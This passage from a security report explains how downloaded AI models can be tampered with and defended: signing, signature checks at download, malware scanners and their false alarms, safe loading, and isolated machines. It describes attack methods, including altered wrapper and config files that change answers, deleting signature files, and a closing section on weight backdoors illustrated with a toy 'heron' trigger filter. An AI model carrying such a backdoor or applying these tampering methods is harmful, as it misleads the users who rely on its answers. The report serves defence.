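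The researchers altered the output of all fifteen models they tried by changing only the wrapper and its settings, not the weights. They deliberately made harmless changes, such as adding a notice to the answer, but the same method could reorder a list of recommendations or add advice to trust a source. Splitting the change between the two files also made it harder to find, because neither file looked suspicious alone.

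Without any defense, the attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases on the five models in the main test. It still succeeded in 75% to 82% when a signature covered the weights or software packages but not the wrapper and settings. The signature could not have detected the altered files because it didn't cover them. The researchers attribute results below 100% to factors such as how the tests displayed and read the answers. If every file is signed, the attack fails automatically because the altered files no longer match the signed list.

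A wrapper is a program, so it can print whatever its author likes. A signature on the weights alone would also have passed for the mirror described earlier, which had an altered config.json and an added script.

OMS avoids the problem if the developer signs the whole folder and the user checks all of it. However, the tool lets users exclude files. IBM's command excludes two of Git's own items, which is harmless, but excluding config.json or a Python script would bring the problem back.

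Like a pinned revision, the signature doesn't cover code that config.json loads from a second repository. If the person who altered the wrapper also signed the folder, the signature helps only if the user expected a different signer.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has probably gone furthest in signing models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. These models, which include a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, have a "Signed" badge on their pages. The signature on the Llama model shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are Meta's.

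IBM followed in October 2025 with the signed Granite 4.0 models. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports IBM's claim that these were the world's first models to be both cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. NVIDIA had already been signing models for about seven months, so the claim can only be true of the combination of signing and certification. IBM still calls its signatures experimental and warns that the method may change.

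Even if every developer signed, the signatures wouldn't cover converted copies like those that Liu and Tsai rebuilt.

Hubs could make signing almost effortless for authors. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle in which the hub signed each model as its author uploaded it, using the author's Kaggle login. Kaggle then checked the signature and displayed the result, and users could also download the signature and check it themselves. Authors didn't have to learn a new tool or change how they uploaded.

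OpenSSF writes that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor, but that depends on how well the hub controls who can upload for Meta. The hub also confirms signers' identities in this design, so an intruder who took over its login system could sign as any of its users, though the log would record the signatures. Users are better protected against a break-in at the hub if the developer signs the model before uploading it.

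Hugging Face doesn't appear to check OMS signatures or show whether a model has one. The signature file, model.sig, appears in the file list like any other file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, written by the signing tool's developers, names Hugging Face as a hub that could build the tool in.

That may become more likely under new ownership. In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive, promised to help improve the platform's safety but didn't mention signatures.

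### Who checks them

A signature protects only the people who check it, and much of the software that downloads models doesn't check signatures. Kliukovkin examined this problem in July 2026 for Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run programs across many computers. A company may start new copies of a model there whenever demand rises, with nobody watching the downloads.

Kliukovkin studied KServe, a popular program for running models on Kubernetes. Each time KServe starts a copy of a model from ordinary online storage or a hub, a helper program downloads the files and passes them to the server. The helper doesn't compare the files with a known hash or check a signature. If somebody has replaced the model, the new copy starts normally with the wrong files. Kliukovkin concludes that developers have begun to sign models, but that checking them at download is still manual.

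Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks a model's signature before the model starts. But Kliukovkin notes that the tool works only on jobs an administrator has labeled for checking, and that it examines files after something else has downloaded them.

Kliukovkin proposes putting the signature check inside KServe's download helper. In the strict setting, the model wouldn't start if the signature was wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashed. Treating a missing signature as a failure is essential, because an attacker who can replace the model can also delete model.sig. But an attacker could then stop the model from starting just by deleting that file. Kliukovkin accepts this, since a model that doesn't start does less harm than one an attacker has replaced.

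A milder setting would start the model and show a warning. Kliukovkin intends it only for companies that are still adding signatures to their older models, and says it gives no protection. The check happens only once, so another program on the same machine could change the files afterward. The proposal was still under review at the time of the study.

### How long checking takes

The time needed is one possible reason to skip the check. The signature itself covers only a short list, but the computer has to read and hash every byte of the model. Kliukovkin measured how much time this adds to a download:

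| Model size | Download only | Hashing during the download | Hashing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, because the processor could hash each piece while it waited for the next. Hashing the larger model afterward added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the 140 GB model didn't fit in the machine's 32 GB of memory and had to be read from disk a second time.

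These tests used one machine with a fairly slow disk, and they measured only the hashing. Checking the signature takes some extra time, which doesn't grow with the model's size. Someone who runs the standard tool on a folder they have already downloaded is hashing after the download, so they should expect the slower result.

A signature check at download wouldn't catch a change that an insider later makes to the files on a company's own disks, so the company might also want to check a model every time it loads it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) built a program called Sentry for this and describe it in *Sentry: Authenticating Machine Learning Artifacts on the Fly*. They mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

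Sentry does the hashing on the graphics card, where the model has to be loaded anyway. Each step of an ordinary SHA-256 calculation needs the result of the one before. That makes poor use of a graphics card, which is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once. Sentry therefore splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes the blocks at the same time. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. A 6.4 GB model has about 780,000 blocks, which 20 rounds of pairing reduce to a single hash.

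Gan and Ghodsi compared this with Sigstore's usual method on a processor, using six older models. Sentry's fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern processors have special circuits for it, and largest with SHA3, another hash function. The biggest model, GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds to hash on the processor, which would fall to about a tenth of a second at 269 times the speed.

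For datasets, Sentry was up to 180 times as fast. It hashes each item and adds the hashes together, so the total stays the same when a training program shuffles the items.

The comparison somewhat favors Sentry. The processor had 64 cores, but the usual method processed each model sequentially, and a Merkle tree would have let the cores share the work too. GPT2-XL, with about 1.6 billion parameters, is also tiny by current standards. Kliukovkin's results suggest that an ordinary processor is fast enough for a single check during a download. Sentry would help most when a company loads the same model many times from very fast storage.

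A developer would also have to sign the hashes that Sentry computes, since they differ from the file hashes in an ordinary model.sig. Sentry's model check covers only the weights in the graphics card's memory, so the tokenizer, chat template and scripts still need a separate check.

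## Malware scans and safe loading

A valid signature shows who approved a file, but the file may still contain malware. Hugging Face therefore scans uploads and shows the results beside each file. The scanners examine a file's contents, not its uploader. An exact copy of OpenAI's weights should get the same result in a stranger's account as in OpenAI's own, so a clean result is no evidence that a repository is official.

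### The scanners on Hugging Face

In 2024 Hugging Face used two malware scanners, ClamAV and PickleScan, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024). It has since added results from three security companies:

| Scanner | What it checks |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | patterns from known malware |
| PickleScan | which functions a pickle file imports |
| Guardian (Protect AI) | whether a model file could run code |
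| JFrog | what the code in a model file would do |
| VirusTotal | whether its database has a result for the same file |

ClamAV now also detects some risky code in .pt and .pkl model files, according to Cisco. VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear beside files on the Hugging Face hub, with links to its full reports. Hugging Face looks up each file by its hash, as xcid and bquintero (2025) explain in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*. The lookup only returns results for files VirusTotal has already analyzed, so it can miss new malware, which usually has a new hash.

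Guardian and JFrog treat code in a model differently. Guardian counts any ability to run code as a risk, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025). JFrog's scanner analyzes the code for signs of harm, because code in a weights file "is not always malicious" (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*).

### What "safe", "suspicious" and "unsafe" mean

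The scanners don't seem to share one set of definitions for their labels. In Guardian's reports, "suspicious" usually means that a file could run code, and "unsafe" means that the scanner found code it considers dangerous. Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, a report on a test repository, uses "suspicious" for a model layer that can run code and "unsafe" for a layer where the scanner detected such code. PickleScan's middle label on Hugging Face is "caution".

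A "Safe" label means only that the scanner found no problem it can recognize. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that a scanner can report "No issue" for a format it doesn't support. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no label may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

Official files can trigger warnings too. For *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected Hugging Face's labels for 8,859 pickle files in popular new repositories. The hub labeled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". One of the "caution" files came from NVIDIA and had 1.5 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious.

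Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. YOLO files use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Malware can use the same function, so a scanner that checks only function names can't distinguish YOLO files from malware.

JFrog (2025) found the same problem a year earlier, reporting that over 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked "unsafe" were false alarms. JFrog sells a scanner meant to avoid such mistakes, so it had a reason to stress them, but Qin and colleagues' result supports its finding. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million monthly downloads, and warned that users learn to ignore the label.

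Many users may never see the label, because a program that loads a model by name doesn't open its web page. Nguyen and colleagues found the flagged model lxyuan/distilbert-student in 449 projects on GitHub.

A user who sees a warning should open the report and find the reason. If the file is official and the reason is a common function such as `getattr`, the warning is probably a false alarm. The same warning on a file from an unknown account is a good reason to choose another model, because the user has nobody trustworthy to ask about it.

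### How many malicious models the scans find

The older counts are now mainly of historical interest. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 from Hugging Face. By April 2025, Protect AI had flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious, out of 1.41 million repositories. Protect AI's count is far higher because it includes every model with a warning, while Zhao and colleagues counted only those they judged malicious.

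The best recent figures come from *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), in which Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Their program, ModelShield, loads and runs each model and records actions such as opening files or connecting to a server. It found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and none among the 30,000 from ModelScope or the 10,000 from Kaggle.

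Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model with the 10.2 kB weights file. None of Hugging Face's scanners had detected it in three days. The other, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, collected information about the victim's computer and sent it to outside servers.

ModelShield probably missed some malicious models. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. Only eight of these were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of the eight.

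The other 557 flags, nearly 99% of the total, were false alarms. As with warnings about new accounts, this is mainly because malicious models are rare. The scanners wrongly flagged only about 5.6% of harmless models.

The scanners' performance also depends heavily on the test. Ali and Case tried them on an older public collection as well as on the 41 new cases:

| Scanner | Malicious files caught, older collection (of 84) | Harmless files flagged, older collection (of 252) | Malicious models caught, 2026 sweep (of 41) |
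|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan caught 94% of the older malicious files but only 56% of the new ones. Scanner developers may have had time to learn from the older collection, which would make 56% the better guide to new malware. ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because that column covers the 41 models ModelShield itself found. Of the 37 files it missed in the older collection, 23 did nothing harmful when they ran, and many of those only printed a message. Another four contained code for Windows, while ModelShield ran on Linux.

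Qin and colleagues found a higher false-alarm rate for PickleScan, which wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless files. But nearly all their test files lacked a valid scan result from Hugging Face, so they may not be typical. The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, relies on a language model to assess how a file uses each risky function. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless files in their test and caught all 92 malicious ones.

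These figures don't measure the combined accuracy of Hugging Face's scanners. The studies tested PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, but they tested Protect AI's free ModelScan rather than its Guardian scanner, and neither study tested JFrog's scanner. Researchers have also built malicious files that several widely used scanners miss. Perhaps one model in a thousand or fewer is malicious, so a clean result mostly confirms that a model is safe, which was already likely. A clean result is least reliable when an attacker has tested the file on the same scanners before uploading it.

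### Loading a model of uncertain origin

Sometimes a user has checked everything available and still doesn't know who made a model. The safest choice is a similar model from a known developer. If there isn't one, four precautions remove most of the danger to the computer:

| Precaution | Threat it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Load only safetensors weights | code hidden in a pickle file | separate code files |
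| Refuse custom model code | Python files that run during loading | scripts the user starts by hand |
| Read every script before running it | openly harmful commands | harm the reader doesn't recognize |
| Use a machine without passwords or keys | theft of those secrets | damage to that machine and bad answers |

The first two take one line in Hugging Face's Transformers library:

`AutoModel.from_pretrained("ACCOUNT/MODEL", revision="COMMIT", use_safetensors=True, trust_remote_code=False)`

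With `use_safetensors=True`, the library raises an error if the repository has only pickle weights, instead of loading them. This is rarely a problem, since Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, PyTorch can load it in a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which accepts numbers and simple data types and blocks imports. Keras has a similar "safe mode". These modes are much safer than unrestricted loading, but they can have bugs. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, including Keras's safe mode, and each flaw let a malicious file run code. Anyone who relies on such a mode should keep the software up to date and still use an isolated machine.

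Strict loaders also reject some harmless models. One called PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files in the older collection above, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

Refusing custom code matters because that code runs with all the permissions of the program that loads it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found around 45,000 repositories with custom code across five hubs. Hugging Face alone had about 2.1 million models then, so a user who refuses custom code can still load the great majority. Some well-known models, including DeepSeek-R1, have used custom code, so needing it is not a sign of malice, but someone has to read the code or trust its author.

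Reading a script is most useful when the harmful part is easy to see. The loader script that HiddenLayer found in the fake Privacy Filter didn't contain the final malware, but it downloaded a command and ran it. Loading a model doesn't require that, so that step is reason enough not to run the script. Long blocks of unreadable text are another bad sign. Someone who doesn't know Python can ask an AI model to explain the script, though an attacker could write comments meant to mislead the model. It is better not to run a script if part of it remains unclear.

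### Setting up an isolated machine

The isolated machine can be a spare computer, a rented cloud server or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. A container is convenient but usually gives weaker protection, because it shares the core of the operating system with the computer it runs on.

The machine should have no saved passwords, browser logins, cryptocurrency wallets or access to the user's normal folders. It also shouldn't have a Hugging Face token, which a public model doesn't require. The malware in cgruzicka/test-lora-weights copied the computer's environment variables, settings where programmers often store secret keys. It would have gotten little of value from a machine with no keys.

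Disconnecting the machine from the network after the download stops malware from sending data out or receiving commands. On a company network, it also keeps the malware from reaching other computers.

A model that loads once without trouble can still be harmful. In 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, the harmful code ran only when the model was in use. The model should therefore stay on the isolated machine, and the user should erase that machine afterward instead of reconnecting it.

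### Weights trained to misbehave

None of these scans or precautions detects a model that someone has trained to give bad answers. JFrog mentions hidden backdoors, which don't need any code and make a model return the attacker's chosen answer when a particular input appears.

A toy fraud filter shows why. The filter scores each message and blocks it if the score is above 0. The score starts at −1. The filter adds 2 if the message asks for a password and 1 if it contains a link. A fourth number applies to messages with the word "heron". In the original filter that number is 0, and an attacker has changed it to −5:

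| Message | Original filter | Tampered filter |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a password and has a link | 2, blocked | 2, blocked |
| The same, with the word "heron" | 2, blocked | −3, let through |

Each version consists of four numbers and could be stored in a safetensors file. The value −5 would not trigger a malware scanner. A program like ModelShield would not distinguish the two versions either, because both filters do the same additions and neither accesses other files or the network. Ordinary tests would reveal the problem only if they happened to include the word "heron".

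In a real language model, training can spread such a change over millions of weights, so there may be no single number that stands out. The model might then give a wrong answer about one company, or write code with a security hole for certain projects. Neither would look like malware when the model loads.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the "Backdoor Threats" heading in Guardian's reports covers hidden changes to a model's architecture, such as an extra branch that certain inputs activate. A scanner can look for such a branch because it is part of the network's design. The heading doesn't cover backdoors in the weights, so an empty one is no evidence that the weights are free of them.

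Running the model on an isolated machine can't prevent this kind of harm, because the user still takes its answers and uses them elsewhere. As with an altered tokenizer, the danger is greater for agents. If the developer's original is available, hashes that match it rule out later tampering with the weights. Otherwise, it makes sense to use the model only where a person will check its answers or a wrong answer would do little damage.
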